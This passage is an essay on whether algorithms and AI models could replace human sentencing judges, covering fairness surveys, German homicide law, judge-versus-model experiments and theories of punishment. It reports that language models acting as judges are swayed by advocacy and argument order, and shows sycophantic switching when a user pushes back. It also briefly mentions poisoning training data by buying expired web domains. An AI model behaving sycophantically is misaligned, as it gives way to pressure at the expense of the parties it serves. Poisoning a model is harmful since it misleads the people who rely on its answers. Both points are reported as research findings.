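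The effect of allocution on defendants is much less clear. Burger-Caplan observes that researchers have paid little attention to defendants' views, although some scholars think the chance to speak has value beyond any mitigating facts it brings out. Lawyers and judges often defend the hearing by describing what it means to the person being sentenced, but few of them seem to have asked defendants.

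### Would a hearing before a machine seem fair?

An automated sentencing program could invite the defendant to speak, ask questions and explain its decision. Chen and colleagues tested whether that would make it seem fairer. In two experiments, they asked a large sample of Americans to read short descriptions of a case about bail, sentencing or a consumer dispute and rate how fair the procedure was. The descriptions varied in whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether there was a hearing, and whether people could understand the decision.

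Participants rated human judges as fairer than algorithmic ones, a difference the researchers call the "human-AI fairness gap". But they still saw some value in a hearing before a machine. The chance to speak raised the ratings of both kinds of judge, so an algorithm that offered a hearing or an understandable decision could close some or all of the gap with a human judge who offered neither.

Suppose people rate a human judge 4 out of 7 without a hearing and an algorithm 3, and that a hearing adds 1 point to each. The algorithm with a hearing now ties with the human without one, but a human who holds a hearing scores 5. Chen and colleagues' idea therefore works best where people currently get no hearing, as in some small disputes. A defendant facing prison normally gets a hearing already, so offering one would do much less to help a machine catch up. A program that sentenced from the file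 would score 2 points below a human judge who held a hearing, losing one point for being a machine and another for the missing hearing.

Participants preferred human judges mainly because they expected them to be more accurate and thorough. Whether the person in the case had a voice, or whether the judge understood that person's point of view, explained less of the preference. If that is right, evidence that a program makes better decisions could weaken this preference. However, this part of the analysis was exploratory, and people who like a judge for one reason may rate that judge highly on everything.

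*Accuracy and the Robot Judge* (Hasday, 2025) describes automated baseball umpires that judge pitches more accurately than human umpires, who get about 8 percent wrong. Even critics of the automated umpires concede this, but some still want a human behind the plate. More accurate sentencing may likewise fail to win over some people who want a human judge.

In newer experiments, reported in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) asked 7,651 participants about decisions made by a human, by an algorithm, or by a human who had reviewed an algorithm's recommendation. Having a human make the final decision removed the fairness gap overall, even when that human barely looked at the case. The gap closed completely among white and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals. The researchers warn of "human-washing", where a token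 human makes a bad system look acceptable. A court could apparently satisfy much of the public by having a judge glance at the algorithm's recommendation and sign it, even though the defendant would be no better heard than before.

In all these experiments about courts, the participants were imagining someone else's case. They weren't waiting to learn whether they would see their children that night, and a short written description can't convey what it is like to plead with a machine. Real defendants might care far more than the participants did about having a human judge, or they might care less, particularly if their last judge gave them only 30 seconds.

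In *Ruled by robots* (2024), an experiment outside the courts, participants with a personal stake in the outcome chose whether a human or an algorithm would decide how to redistribute money. More than 60 percent chose the algorithm, though not because they expected a human to be biased. Yet participants rated the decisions more favourably when humans had made them. Their ratings depended mainly on how much they stood to gain and on what they considered a fair split, so a defendant sentenced to ten years may think poorly of the decision whether a human or an algorithm made it.

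## Why is legal qualification said to need a human judge?

A man who kills someone with a single punch could face 15 years in prison, a fine or no punishment, depending on which offence the court decides he committed. This decision, called legal qualification, sets the range of possible sentences, so getting it wrong can harm a defendant far more than misreading his apology.

In American federal courts, most qualification is over by the time of sentencing. The defendant has usually pleaded guilty to a named offence, which a sentencing program could take as input. Some qualification remains, such as deciding whether a toy gun is a "dangerous weapon" under the guidelines. In Germany, the same judges decide on guilt and sentence in a single judgment, so a program that replaced them would have to do both.

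### One punch under German law

Suppose Karl and Erik quarrel over a taxi. Karl punches Erik once in the face. Erik falls, hits his head on the kerb and dies two days later.

The court first establishes what happened, using witnesses, camera footage and the post-mortem. If a reasonable doubt remains about a fact, the court must assume whichever version is better for Karl.

The court then picks a rule that might fit. Since a man is dead, the obvious candidate is intentional killing, under section 212 of the German Criminal Code. (Murder, which carries a life sentence, requires something more, such as treachery or greed.) The court breaks the rule into its elements and tests each one. Someone must have died, Karl must have caused the death, and he must have intended it. The first two are easy, because Erik would be alive if Karl hadn't hit him.

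Intent is harder to judge. Karl intended Erik's death if he wanted it or if he recognised that the punch might kill Erik and accepted that. Lawyers call the second conditional intent. If he saw the danger but seriously trusted that nothing so bad would happen, he was only negligent. The difference depends on Karl's attitude to a risk that he may have considered for less than a second. One blow with a bare fist would rarely persuade a court that he had accepted a death, though kicking Erik's head while Erik lay on the ground might.

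If the court can't establish intent to kill, it considers section 227, bodily injury causing death. This requires that Karl meant to hurt Erik, that the death resulted from the particular danger of that injury, and that Karl could have foreseen it. A hard punch can obviously knock a man over, so a court would probably find that these requirements were met. But if Karl had given Erik a light slap that burst a blood vessel nobody knew was weak, he couldn't have foreseen the death and would be guilty only of bodily injury.

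Perhaps Karl didn't mean to hurt Erik, and only swung his arm to get free when Erik grabbed his sleeve. The court would then consider negligent killing, and ask whether Karl was careless and could have foreseen that someone might die.

A punch that meets every element of an offence is still lawful if it was self-defence, so the court has to return to the facts. Nobody may yet have asked the witnesses whether Erik raised his fist first. The court must decide whether Erik was attacking Karl or about to, and whether the punch was necessary, in that nothing milder would reliably have stopped him. It must also consider whether the law should restrict Karl's right to defend himself, for instance because he deliberately provoked the attack. If the defence succeeds, the court acquits Karl even though Erik died, because the test applies to the punch, not its result. If Karl wrongly thought that Erik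 was about to hit him, the court would not convict him of an intentional offence, but it could still convict him of negligent killing if the mistake was careless.

| What the court finds | Offence | Sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Karl accepted that Erik might die | Intentional killing | 5 to 15 years, or life in especially serious cases |
| He meant to hurt Erik and could have foreseen the death | Bodily injury causing death | 3 to 15 years |
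| He meant to hurt Erik but couldn't have foreseen the death | Bodily injury | Up to 5 years, or a fine |
| He carelessly caused a foreseeable death without meaning to hurt Erik, or through a careless mistake about being attacked | Negligent killing | Up to 5 years, or a fine |
| He used necessary force against a real attack | None | Acquittal |

For the first two offences, the range drops to between one and ten years in a "less serious case". That could apply if Erik had enraged Karl on the spot with a grave insult that Karl had done nothing to provoke. The court chooses a sentence only after it has fixed the range, and it might consider Karl's remorse when making that choice.

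### Reading intent and weighing words

One argument for a human judge is that nobody can see intent, so a court has to infer it from how hard Karl hit, what he shouted and whether he called an ambulance. Judges may also look for it in his demeanour at the trial, but people are poor at reading minds that way. The better evidence is what he did on the night, and a program could receive that in writing. The argument is therefore a stronger reason to test how well a program infers intent than to think it never could.

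Another argument is that some legal terms call for evaluation. English and American law often uses "reasonable", and the German rules in Karl's case depend on "necessary" and "less serious". Camera footage can show how far apart the two men stood, but not whether a shove would have been enough, because that partly depends on how much risk of a broken nose Karl had to accept to spare Erik. A program can predict what most judges would say, but critics reply that a judge is supposed to decide the question, not predict how others would answer it.

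Even precisely defined words can cause this trouble. The rules of baseball define the strike zone, the area a pitch must pass through to count as a strike, in three dimensions. Yet Hasday points out that human umpires usually don't call a strike when the ball only clips the zone's edge, and that this fits what players and fans expect. A machine that applied the written rule exactly would call strikes that umpires customarily don't, so someone has to decide whether the text or the custom is the standard before anyone can count the machine's mistakes.

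Judges have already asked chatbots about this kind of word. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* describes a federal appeal judge who asked one whether installing an in-ground trampoline was "landscaping" under an insurance policy. He found the answer helpful, though the case was decided on other grounds.

Elisabeth Paar, the legal scholar who doubts that machines can understand feelings, also argues that judges move back and forth between the facts and the law. Which facts matter depends on the rule, and a new fact can make a different rule relevant, as Erik's raised fist does. Paar concedes that a program could be built to work this way, but doubts that it would detect when a small detail requires a complete rethink.

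That is a reasonable worry about a program that receives a finished file and returns one answer. A better program could list the facts that would change the result, print questions such as "Did Erik raise his fist first?" and wait for somebody to find out. Researchers could then measure whether these were the right questions by comparing the program's performance with that of judges working on the same file.

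### Learning the law from its results

Paar also objects to how machines learn. A judge starts with a general rule and applies it to a case, whereas a program trained on past cases starts with the facts and outcomes of many cases and finds a pattern that connects them. It might learn that people who kill with one punch are usually convicted of bodily injury causing death, without receiving the text of section 227.

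A program that learns from old decisions treats them as correct, including those a court ought to overrule, and it can't follow a change in the law until there are enough new cases to learn from. Paar thinks hybrid systems, which add explicit legal rules to the learned patterns, imitate a judge more closely. She still thinks they fall short, because such a system could find that a fact satisfies an element of an offence without reflecting on why it does or what follows from it.

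The objection applies well to the Malaysian sentencing tool, which its designers fitted to past sentences, but less well to a modern language model. Anyone can give such a model the text of section 227, tell it to work through the elements, and replace the text on the day a new law takes effect. The model learned to handle language from examples, but it doesn't have to infer the rule from the results of past cases.

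Paar would answer that the model still doesn't comprehend the words. If applying rules correctly requires comprehension, a model without it should make mistakes. Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein (2026), in *Generative Misinterpretation*, argue that language models are "not yet fit for use in judicial chambers". The "yet" matters because an objection to today's models may not apply to later ones.

### A war crimes appeal

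The best-known experiment on this question was first run with human judges. In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave 31 American federal judges an appeal based on a real case from the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. They varied whether an earlier ruling, or precedent, supported the decision under appeal and whether the file made the defendant sympathetic. Only the precedent was legally relevant.

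The precedent had no detectable effect on whether judges upheld the decision, but the rate at which they did so differed by 45 percent between the two defendants. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant. In their written reasons, the judges discussed the precedent and other legal and policy points but didn't mention the defendant's character.

The experiment split 31 judges across four versions of the case, about eight for each, so it could easily have missed a modest effect of precedent. But Spamann later ran a similar test on 299 judges from seven countries, including Germany, and again found no effect of precedent (*Judges in the Lab*, 2021). *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision Making* (2024) reports the opposite behavior in 91 students from elite American law schools, who followed the precedent and ignored the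 sympathy.

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave the same appeal to GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI. As with the students, the precedent strongly affected its decisions and the defendant's character didn't. Posner and Saran tried to make it act more like the judges, for instance by asking it to predict how a panel would rule or by telling it to consider sympathy. It acknowledged the sympathetic facts but still dismissed them as legally irrelevant.

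Posner and Saran call GPT-4o a "formalist judge, not a human judge", and they don't mean this entirely as praise. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a summary that Anthropic's model Claude drafted and they lightly edited, argues that experienced judges are presumably better at judging than students, so a program that resembles the students has probably missed something. Judges may have learned when following a rule strictly would be unjust.

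The judges may have been acting on wisdom, but the experiment can't show this because prejudice would have produced the same data. The researchers who designed the original study describe the effect of sympathy as bias.

For qualification, GPT-4o's behaviour looks like an advantage. Karl's charm shouldn't turn bodily injury causing death into negligent killing, since neither offence has an element that depends on it. Choosing a sentence within the range is different because the law encourages the judge to consider what sort of person Karl is, so a program that treated his whole character as irrelevant at that stage would make a legal mistake. Posner and Saran themselves doubt that there are many cases where strict rule-following is desirable and emotion might distort a judge's view.

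Their later work uses a civil case about a car accident. In *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, Klerman and Spamann (2022) had given 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide it. Klerman and Spamann found at best weak evidence that the law affected the decisions, and this time no evidence of a sympathy effect. Judges evidently don't always favour the more appealing party, so the war crimes result shouldn't be generalised to all human judging.

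In a lecture in April 2026, Posner described the results of the new experiment, in which human judges and AI models had to decide which jurisdiction's law applied. The judges reached inconsistent outcomes and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong, while the models applied the governing rules consistently and without mistakes. This is strong evidence against the claim that a machine can't apply a legal rule to facts. However, the researchers counted any departure from the law as an error, even where the law was a flexible standard that arguably left the judge some discretion.

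Both experiments also supplied the facts in writing, so they do not show how a model would handle three drunk witnesses who disagree about who raised a fist.

### When the better advocate wins

Karl's lawyer will say that Erik attacked first, and the prosecutor will say that he didn't. The court has to take both arguments seriously without rewarding whoever argues better. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, tested whether language models can do this.

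The researchers took 15 appeals in which the real judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. They chose split decisions because these have no agreed right answer. Four models acted as advocates and wrote 1,200 arguments, covering both sides of every case. The researchers then gave the facts and one argument from each side to 20 models (counting versions with different settings separately) and asked who should win. The two arguments always came from different advocates.

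Each advocate appeared on either side at random. If the quality of the advocacy made no difference, each would therefore win about half the time. For a pair of advocates A and B, Suttle and Lillis calculated

persuadability = |wins for A − wins for B| ÷ (2 × number of trials)

If A wins 75 trials out of 100 and B wins 25, the result is 50 ÷ 200, or 0.25. A score of 0 means it made no difference who argued the case, and 0.5 means the same advocate always won.

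The advocate made a difference to all 20 AI judges. On average, the stronger advocate won between 58 and 71 percent of the time, depending on which model was judging. In each judge's most lopsided pairing, the figure ranged from 63 percent to over 90 percent. The large commercial models were steadier than some of the others, at about 66 to 79 percent. According to Scottish Legal News' *Study: AI judges risk being too persuadable*, the researchers fear that AI judges would favour people with better lawyers or more sophisticated AI tools.

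Good arguments ought to win more often, so these figures don't show that the models were too persuadable. If one advocate notices a legal point that the other misses, the judge should respond to it. Suttle and Lillis had an advocate argue against itself, one version with a summary of the arguments from the real case and one without. The version with the summary won more often in all eight comparisons, but usually by a small margin. Legal content therefore had some influence, and it is unclear how much of the rest was style. Suttle and Lillis tested only models as judges, so the results don't show that human judges are harder to sway.

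A low persuadability score isn't necessarily good either. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, had the lowest average score when set to minimal reasoning. But it changed its decision 58 percent of the time when the researchers swapped the order of the two sides, so it seems to have been close to guessing.

Swapping the order of the arguments changed 11 to 18 percent of the decisions made by the large commercial models. Some of that may be ordinary inconsistency. When given no arguments to read, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave its usual answer to a case about nine times in ten. A model like that could give different answers in 15 to 20 percent of repeated runs, which is more than the 11 percent of its decisions that the swap changed. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its usual answer at least 95 percent of the time, but the swap changed 16 to 18 percent of its decisions, so the order of the arguments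 probably did affect that model.

The researchers also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 decide a case without arguments, then gave it an argument for the side it had rejected. The model switched sides 11 to 18 percent of the time when the argument came in a fresh question, but 55 to 66 percent of the time when it came as a reply to the model's own earlier answer. Suttle and Lillis attribute this weakness to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user that comes from training models to be helpful.

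A court could reduce some of these problems by running each case several times in both orders and sending it to a person if the answers differed. Newer models may also be more consistent than the ones in this test. Persuadability is a serious reason not to let these models decide close cases alone, but it is a fault in their performance that engineers may be able to fix.

### The right answer for the wrong reasons

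*John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* (Ebrahimi Afrouzi, 2024) offers an argument meant to hold however good the machines become. The argument starts by assuming a machine that always reaches the decision a good human judge would reach.

The argument uses two imaginary judges. One is a Martian who knows the position of every particle in the universe and can calculate, from physics alone, the ink marks a human judge would make on the page. The other is a "syntax monster", which has studied the arrangement of words in all existing texts and can predict every word of the judgment from those patterns. Both produce the same ruling that the human judge would have written.

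Suppose the ruling is that Tom must pay Chris ten shillings, and Tom asks why. If they answered honestly, the Martian would say that certain particles were in certain places, and the monster would say that certain words tend to follow certain others. Neither answer gives Tom a reason why he *ought* to pay. A human judge might give a bad reason, such as one based on a misreading of the contract, but it would be the right kind of answer, and Tom could dispute it.

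Ebrahimi Afrouzi says that any AI resembling today's technology is in the monster's position because it produces decisions from correlations. A legal system worth having requires decisions made for the right sort of reasons, so on this view even a perfect prediction of the judge's ruling isn't a valid ruling. Paar makes a related point using Wittgenstein's distinction between following a rule and merely behaving in accordance with it.

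The argument doesn't rule out risk scores. Ebrahimi Afrouzi accepts that the monster could replace an economist who forecasts the market, because the economist relies on correlations too. A forecast of reoffending also relies on correlations. But a court still needs a reason why a high predicted risk should mean a longer sentence, and the forecast can't provide one.

The reasons a language model gives may have little to do with how it reached its answer, even though its explanation in Tom's case would refer to the contract and not to word patterns. Posner lists this among the main obstacles to AI judges. Human judges have the same problem to some extent. In the war crimes experiment, they cited the precedent, which had no detectable effect on their decisions, and left out the defendant's character, which did affect them. If a ruling is invalid whenever the stated reasons aren't the real ones,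 many human rulings are in doubt too. Ebrahimi Afrouzi could answer that a human judge, unlike the monster, is at least capable of deciding for the right reasons.

The argument depends on whether a real AI is like the monster. A neuroscientist could in principle explain a judge's ruling by describing which brain cells fired. That would be as useless to Tom as the Martian's answer, but nobody would conclude from it that the judge had no reasons. Similarly, describing an AI in terms of correlations doesn't prove that there is nothing else to say about how it decides. Ebrahimi Afrouzi defines the monster as having nothing else, but somebody would have to show that this is true of actual machines, and it isn't obvious how.

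In his 2019 essay *Chief Justice Robots*, the American law professor Eugene Volokh proposed judging an AI judge by its written opinions. If a program can regularly beat human judges in opinion-writing competitions, and its makers can protect it from hacking, he thinks people should in principle accept it as a judge, whether or not it uses anything like human judgement. Hasday describes this measure as expert opinion, since it depends on whether people who know the law find the program more persuasive.

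One advantage of this test is that someone could run it. It is also close to how lawyers already evaluate judges, whose thoughts they can't inspect either. But readers can assess an opinion only on the facts it includes. A well-argued judgment convicting Karl might leave out the witness who saw Erik raise his fist, and a panel that read only the judgment would never know. The panel would also need the evidence, which makes the competition much slower.

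Persuasive writing can also support either side. In Suttle and Lillis's experiment, advocate models argued for both parties in every case, and if there was a right answer at all, at least one side was presumably wrong. Volokh's test would be more convincing if the panel compared opinions that reached opposite results in the same case.

His condition about hacking may be hard to meet. In Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT replace judges*, a panellist describes research by Google computer scientists, who found that someone could plant a false fact in a language model's training data by buying expired web domains for as little as $60.

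Hasday suggests instead counting how often the program and a trial judge each match what judges decide on appeal. This measure doesn't reward style, but it assumes the appeal judges are right. Neither measure would satisfy Ebrahimi Afrouzi, because the monster would pass both.

### When the law leaves a choice

A judge can sometimes apply every accepted method of interpretation and still have two defensible answers. This could easily happen when deciding whether Erik's insult was grave enough to make this a "less serious case". The court must still choose, and Paar says the law entrusts that choice to the particular judge who hears the case.

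She argues that a program trained on past decisions can't make this choice properly. If similar insults led to different results before different judges, training treats the differences as noise to be averaged out. Even if the program found an identical case, it would be copying another judge's choice rather than making its own. This objection doesn't depend on the program making mistakes, so better technology wouldn't remove it.

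Hasday sees more value in copying the majority. He relies on the Condorcet jury theorem, under which the majority of a group is right more often than any one member if the members judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong. If each of 11 judges is right 60 percent of the time, the majority is right about 75 percent of the time. A program that reliably predicted what most judges would decide could therefore be more accurate than the single judge it replaced. But if each judge is right only 40 percent of the time, the majority's accuracy falls to about 25 percent.

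The theorem also assumes that the judges' question has a correct answer, and there may be no correct answer to how much insult makes a killing less serious. Following the majority would still help, because Karl's sentence would depend less on which court heard his case. Defendants who have seen a harsher judge give someone else ten years for the same act may care more about this consistency than about who exercised the discretion.

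Posner takes the opposite view of close cases. He said in his lecture that if a case comes down to a coin toss, a person should toss the coin so that others can dispute the result. A person would toss it no more accurately than a machine, so his preference makes sense only if it matters that someone can answer for the choice, even when either choice would have been lawful.

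## Must a person pronounce the punishment?

Suppose a woman called Dana admits burgling a neighbour's house, and a good judge and a sentencing program would both give her 18 months in prison. Any remaining objection to letting the program decide must be about who punishes her or how, since the length of her sentence would be the same.

That assumption removes some familiar objections. In June 2026 Lord Sumption, a retired justice of the UK Supreme Court, argued that AI should never displace the judge, according to Scottish Legal News' *Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges*. He wrote that AI lacks "an ability to empathise with human beings", and that judges need impressions and moral and emotional responses as well as logic. He also thinks people will accept an adverse decision less readily from a machine than from a person. He doesn't mind judges using AI to review the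 documents in a large fraud case, as long as courts are open about it.

If empathy matters because it leads to better sentences, Dana has no reason to complain about a program that reached the same sentence. Downes (2026) has the same problem in *I would rather be judged by a robot*, a reply to Zoe McCallum, who would prefer a machine because it knows the law thoroughly and judges the same way at any time of day. Downes thinks being judged by a machine still feels wrong, since people sense countless differences between cases without being able to name them. But if judges sense something relevant that a program misses, their sentences should differ from the program's.

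Sumption's point about acceptance still stands, but it is a prediction about the public. Chen and colleagues' experiments suggest that a human who barely looks at the case may be enough to satisfy most people. Hunter and Bagaric (2022), in *Ethical Use of Artificial Intelligence*, attribute the resistance to an "intrinsic emotional dislike" of computers making important decisions. That dislike might be a good political reason to keep judges, but it doesn't show that the program wrongs Dana. Sumption also says that a judge's work "can never be impersonal", and the best arguments for that claim come from the philosophy of punishment.

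### Who does the condemning?

The American philosopher Joel Feinberg argued in the 1960s that punishment differs from other unpleasant things the state does to people because it expresses condemnation. A parking ticket and a fine for theft may cost the same, but only the fine marks the person who pays it as a wrongdoer. Someone could turn this into an objection to automated sentencing:

1. To punish someone, a court has to condemn what they did.
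2. Only someone who can disapprove of a wrong can condemn it.
3. A program can't disapprove of anything.
4. So a program that sentences Dana without a judge locks her up but doesn't punish her.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because the program need not be the one condemning her. Feinberg himself allowed that punishment may express the attitudes of the people the authority acts for. A judge who thinks drug possession should be legal still condemns it on the state's behalf when sentencing someone for it.

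The same reply applies to the worry that machines lack feeling. In *The AI fear keeping a Chief Justice up at night*, Neilson (2026) reports that Peter Quinlan, the Chief Justice of Western Australia, suggested law could become inhuman without "qualia", the raw feel of conscious experience. Perhaps it could in other ways, but a sentence is still a condemnation when the judge who gives it is bored.

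Legislatures already choose some sentences in advance. Where a mandatory minimum determines the term, Congress chose it years before the crime, yet it would be strange to say that the offender went unpunished. *Sentencing by Computer* (2018) argues that, with the move towards fixed and presumptive penalties, courts can often already calculate the appropriate sentence, at least within a reasonable range, and that the relevant facts are established by the time of sentencing. The claim about facts is too optimistic for cases where the two sides still dispute them at the sentencing hearing, but it fits Dana, who admits everything.

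The Supreme Court ended the mandatory use of the federal sentencing guidelines because judges, rather than juries, had unconstitutionally been finding facts that raised the maximum sentence. The ruling doesn't establish that a person must choose the number of months.

A better version of Feinberg's argument concerns what the state means by a particular sentence. If one burglar gets three years and another gets one, the court has condemned the first burglary more severely. Legislators who enact a points table can read it and decide whether they agree. But if a program learns from thousands of old sentences, legislators may not know that it adds, for example, four months for burgling a house on a weekday. The state would then condemn weekday burglary more severely though nobody had decided that it should.

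The program might also change after the legislature approves it. Lat reports in *AI Can Assist Human Judges, But It Can't Replace Them (Yet)* that Katherine Forrest, a former federal judge, warned about this "model drift". The argument from condemnation is therefore weak against an automated points table and much stronger against a model that nobody can interpret.

It doesn't rule out recommendations, since a judge who considers the program's suggestion and agrees with it can condemn Dana in the ordinary way. But it is a problem for using risk scores to lengthen sentences. If the length of a sentence expresses how wrong the act was, a judge who adds a year because Dana might reoffend has overstated how wrong her act was, even though a human added the year. Condemnation doesn't require a meeting either, since people who have fled are still condemned when courts sentence them in their absence.

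### Talking to the offender

The British philosopher Antony Duff thinks that punishment should communicate with offenders as well as condemn them. A state could condemn Dana through a loudspeaker without caring whether she understood. To communicate with her, the court explains what she did wrong in the hope that she will come to see it for herself, and serving the sentence gives her a way to show that she is sorry. Duff thinks she must remain free to disagree, and that the state should reason with her rather than only try to frighten or condition her into obeying.

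The objection to automated sentencing is that the court must treat Dana as a moral agent, meaning someone who can understand and respond to moral reasons. On this view, treating her that way requires giving her reasons and listening to her answer, which only another moral agent can do.

Even if all of this is right, the other agent might not have to choose the sentence. A program could set the 18-month sentence, and a judge could pronounce it, explain why burglary is wrong and hear what Dana has to say. Judges already do this when a mandatory minimum leaves them no choice.

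It's a poor conversation, though. If the judge thinks 18 months is too long, she must either defend a sentence she disagrees with or tell Dana that the court is wrong. If Dana gives a good reason for a shorter sentence, the judge can't act on it. Anyone who opposes automated sentencing for this reason should probably oppose mandatory minimums too, and some people will gladly accept that.

The problem doesn't arise if the program only recommends a sentence, the judge can reject it, and she has her own reasons when she follows it. A program that outputs only "18 months" doesn't give her an explanation to pass on to the defendant.

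Duff's theory makes the strongest case here for a hearing, because Dana needs a chance to answer. The hearing might not have to be face to face, since people can also reason with each other by video or letter, though less easily. The judge doesn't need to work out from Dana's face whether she is sorry, because Duff sees punishment as an opportunity to repent, which an offender can take up later or never. A judge who is bad at reading demeanour could therefore still hold a good hearing.

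### Judges who could be punished themselves

A judge who jails burglars could be jailed for burglary, but a program has no liberty to lose. The American law professors Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson think this matters. In *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (2023), they use the term "role-reversibility" for the idea that whoever exercises judgement should be "reciprocally vulnerable" to its effects.

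They have to defend both the premise that in some areas of life people should answer only to judges who share this vulnerability, and the premise that criminal justice is one of those areas. They describe the first as a deontic reason, meaning one that doesn't depend on results, so they would keep human judgement in these areas even if machines became better by every measure of usefulness. A reviewer in Jotwell, which publishes reviews of legal scholarship, interprets their position as saying that some kinds of robotic judging simply should not occur.

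It is hard to say how vulnerable a judge must be. In English law only a mother can commit infanticide, yet male judges sentence women for it. A rich judge of 65 could in theory go to prison for shoplifting nappies, but nobody expects it. Henderson and Brennan-Marquez could reply that the criminal law as a whole applies to judges and defendants alike, which is equality enough. That would save the principle but make it less impressive, because almost any adult would then qualify to judge Dana, including one who knows nothing about lives like hers.

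Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replies more directly that role-reversibility is a formal ideal serving other, substantive ends, which AI judges may be able to achieve without it. One such end might be to discourage cruelty, because people are less likely to impose a punishment that they might suffer. The legislators who approve a sentencing program could be sentenced by it themselves, so they would have the same reason for restraint.

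Whether this works depends on whether equality between judge and defendant is valuable in itself. If it is, improving the program's design can't supply it. The example of the rich judge suggests that people mostly want what equality is supposed to bring, such as restraint and some sympathy, and that they don't always get it from human judges.

The objection doesn't apply when a machine only recommends a sentence, because a person still decides. It is also not a reason to require a hearing, since a judge who only reads Dana's file is as vulnerable to punishment as one who meets her.

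### Mercy

Henderson and Brennan-Marquez also think that role-reversibility makes mercy easier, presumably because judges who could themselves be defendants find it easier to be lenient. They say that mercy is central to a humane legal system and impossible to automate "even in principle". Brennan-Marquez seems to have been more cautious in a lecture in February 2026. UConn School of Law's *Mercy, Justice and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarises the lecture's claim as that mercy will be "far harder to automate" than justice.

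The lecture starts from the idea that justice concerns what people deserve, while mercy is by definition undeserved. Suppose that Dana deserves 18 months after the judge has allowed for her age, her guilty plea and everything else in her favour, but the judge gives her 12. If a rule had required the reduction, Dana would have been entitled to it, and it wouldn't have been mercy. A program can reduce sentences only by following a rule or learned pattern, or by chance, and a reduction made by chance would be luck rather than mercy.

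This is a neat argument, but it covers much less than people usually mean by mercy. *Mercy*, a philosophical paper, discusses a drug offender named Jones, whose life sentence President Obama cut in 2015 to the 16 years she had already served. He said the punishment didn't fit the crime. If he was right, Jones got something closer to what she deserved, which is justice by the lecture's definition. A program could in principle search for other sentences far out of proportion to the harm done. Obama granted clemency to dozens of other people on the same day, so correcting a harsh law evidently doesn't require a personal meeting with each prisoner.

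Undeserved leniency is harder to defend. If another woman committed an identical burglary and got the full 18 months, she has a fair complaint about Dana's 12. The judge can't answer it by pointing to a relevant difference between them, because such a difference would make the reduction a matter of justice rather than mercy. Judges may also be merciful to whoever they happen to like, which is a realistic worry given what the mugshot research found about scruffy faces.

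Someone who still values mercy doesn't need the sentencing judge to provide it. A country could automate sentencing and let an official shorten sentences afterwards. The argument from mercy rules out a system in which nobody can shorten a sentence. Louisiana's parole rule comes close to this for prisoners with bad scores, though the governor can still grant clemency.

### Who answers for the sentence?

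Prison is a serious harm, so whoever imposes it should have to justify it and take responsibility if the sentence is wrong. A program can't take responsibility, so on this argument a person must make the decision.

Chakravarti connects this responsibility with the history of the jury. The legal scholar James Whitman traces the idea of reasonable doubt to medieval Christians who feared making a judgement that belonged to God. He suggests that requiring a unanimous verdict gave jurors "moral comfort", because the twelve could share the responsibility. Chakravarti thinks that jurors' unease is part of what makes a conviction legitimate, and that a jury shows it is willing to be accountable by experiencing that unease.

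The same history could support the more cynical conclusion that people have long wanted to punish without feeling too responsible for it. Unanimity helped by spreading the responsibility over twelve jurors, and a sentencing program would help much more. Chakravarti is also writing about verdicts, whereas a judge passing sentence usually bears that responsibility alone.

"Accountability" covers several things that a court might arrange separately. An appeal court could correct a program's mistakes, much as it corrects a judge's. Voters could blame the minister who introduced the program. According to its publisher's description, *Punished by Algorithm*, a book due in January 2027, considers creating a national commission to oversee AI in sentencing. Such a commission could answer for how well the system worked overall.

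It's harder to find someone who can answer for Dana's particular sentence. If she asks why she got 18 months and not 12, the minister may be able to say only that the program does well on average. Congress is in much the same position with mandatory minimums, since it never considered her case. If the sentence came from a published table, somebody could at least show her how it was calculated, but given Ebrahimi Afrouzi's argument about the right sort of reasons, she may deserve a different kind of answer.

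Leaving the final decision to a judge gives Dana someone to ask, but only if the judge really makes the decision. A judge who signs whatever the program suggests will take the blame for a choice she didn't make. Judges need enough time and information to disagree with the program. In a lecture published by the Judiciary of England and Wales (2026), Sir Geoffrey Vos argues that judges and lawyers have "no choice" but to adopt AI to make their work quicker and cheaper. But if the savings come from spending less time on each case, judges will have less time to check the program.

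None of this strictly requires Dana to be in the room. Written reasons from a named judge would do more for accountability than a hearing where the judge explained nothing.

### Compared with what?

The arguments so far rest on a generous picture of human judges, such as Dana's, who has listened to her, thought about the sentence and explained it. *Artificial Intelligence and Sentencing*, a chapter in a 2022 collection edited by Jesper Ryberg and Julian Roberts, reports the philosopher Vincent Chiao's view that people should compare computers with existing practice, not with an ideal that no court has achieved.

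Chiao's comparison makes automated sentencing look much better. In practice, Dana may get a tired judge with twenty other cases that day. The Houston bail magistrates often disagreed about similar cases, and judges have even more to disagree about at sentencing.

The chapter replies that we need to know the ideal, because even a small improvement has to be towards something. That's mostly right. We can sometimes spot a mistake without knowing the ideal, because if two burglars with identical cases get one year and three years, at least one sentence must be wrong. But we can't tell which, and making the sentences equal might not help. Ryberg, in *Sentencing Disparity and Artificial Intelligence*, questions how much using AI to reduce such differences would achieve if the aim is to give people what they deserve.

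Some invented numbers show the difficulty. Suppose both burglars deserve one year.

| | First burglar | Second burglar | Undeserved prison time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two human judges | 1 year | 3 years | 2 years |
| Program that averages the judges | 2 years | 2 years | 2 years |
| Program that copies the harsher judge | 3 years | 3 years | 4 years |

Both programs are consistent. The first spreads the same amount of injustice more evenly, which may be worth something, and the second doubles it. If both burglars had deserved two years, the averaging program would have been right. *Punishment and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that we largely lack the ethical theory needed to say whether an algorithm or a judge sets better sentences. If so, nobody could easily confirm that Dana's program had matched a good judge.

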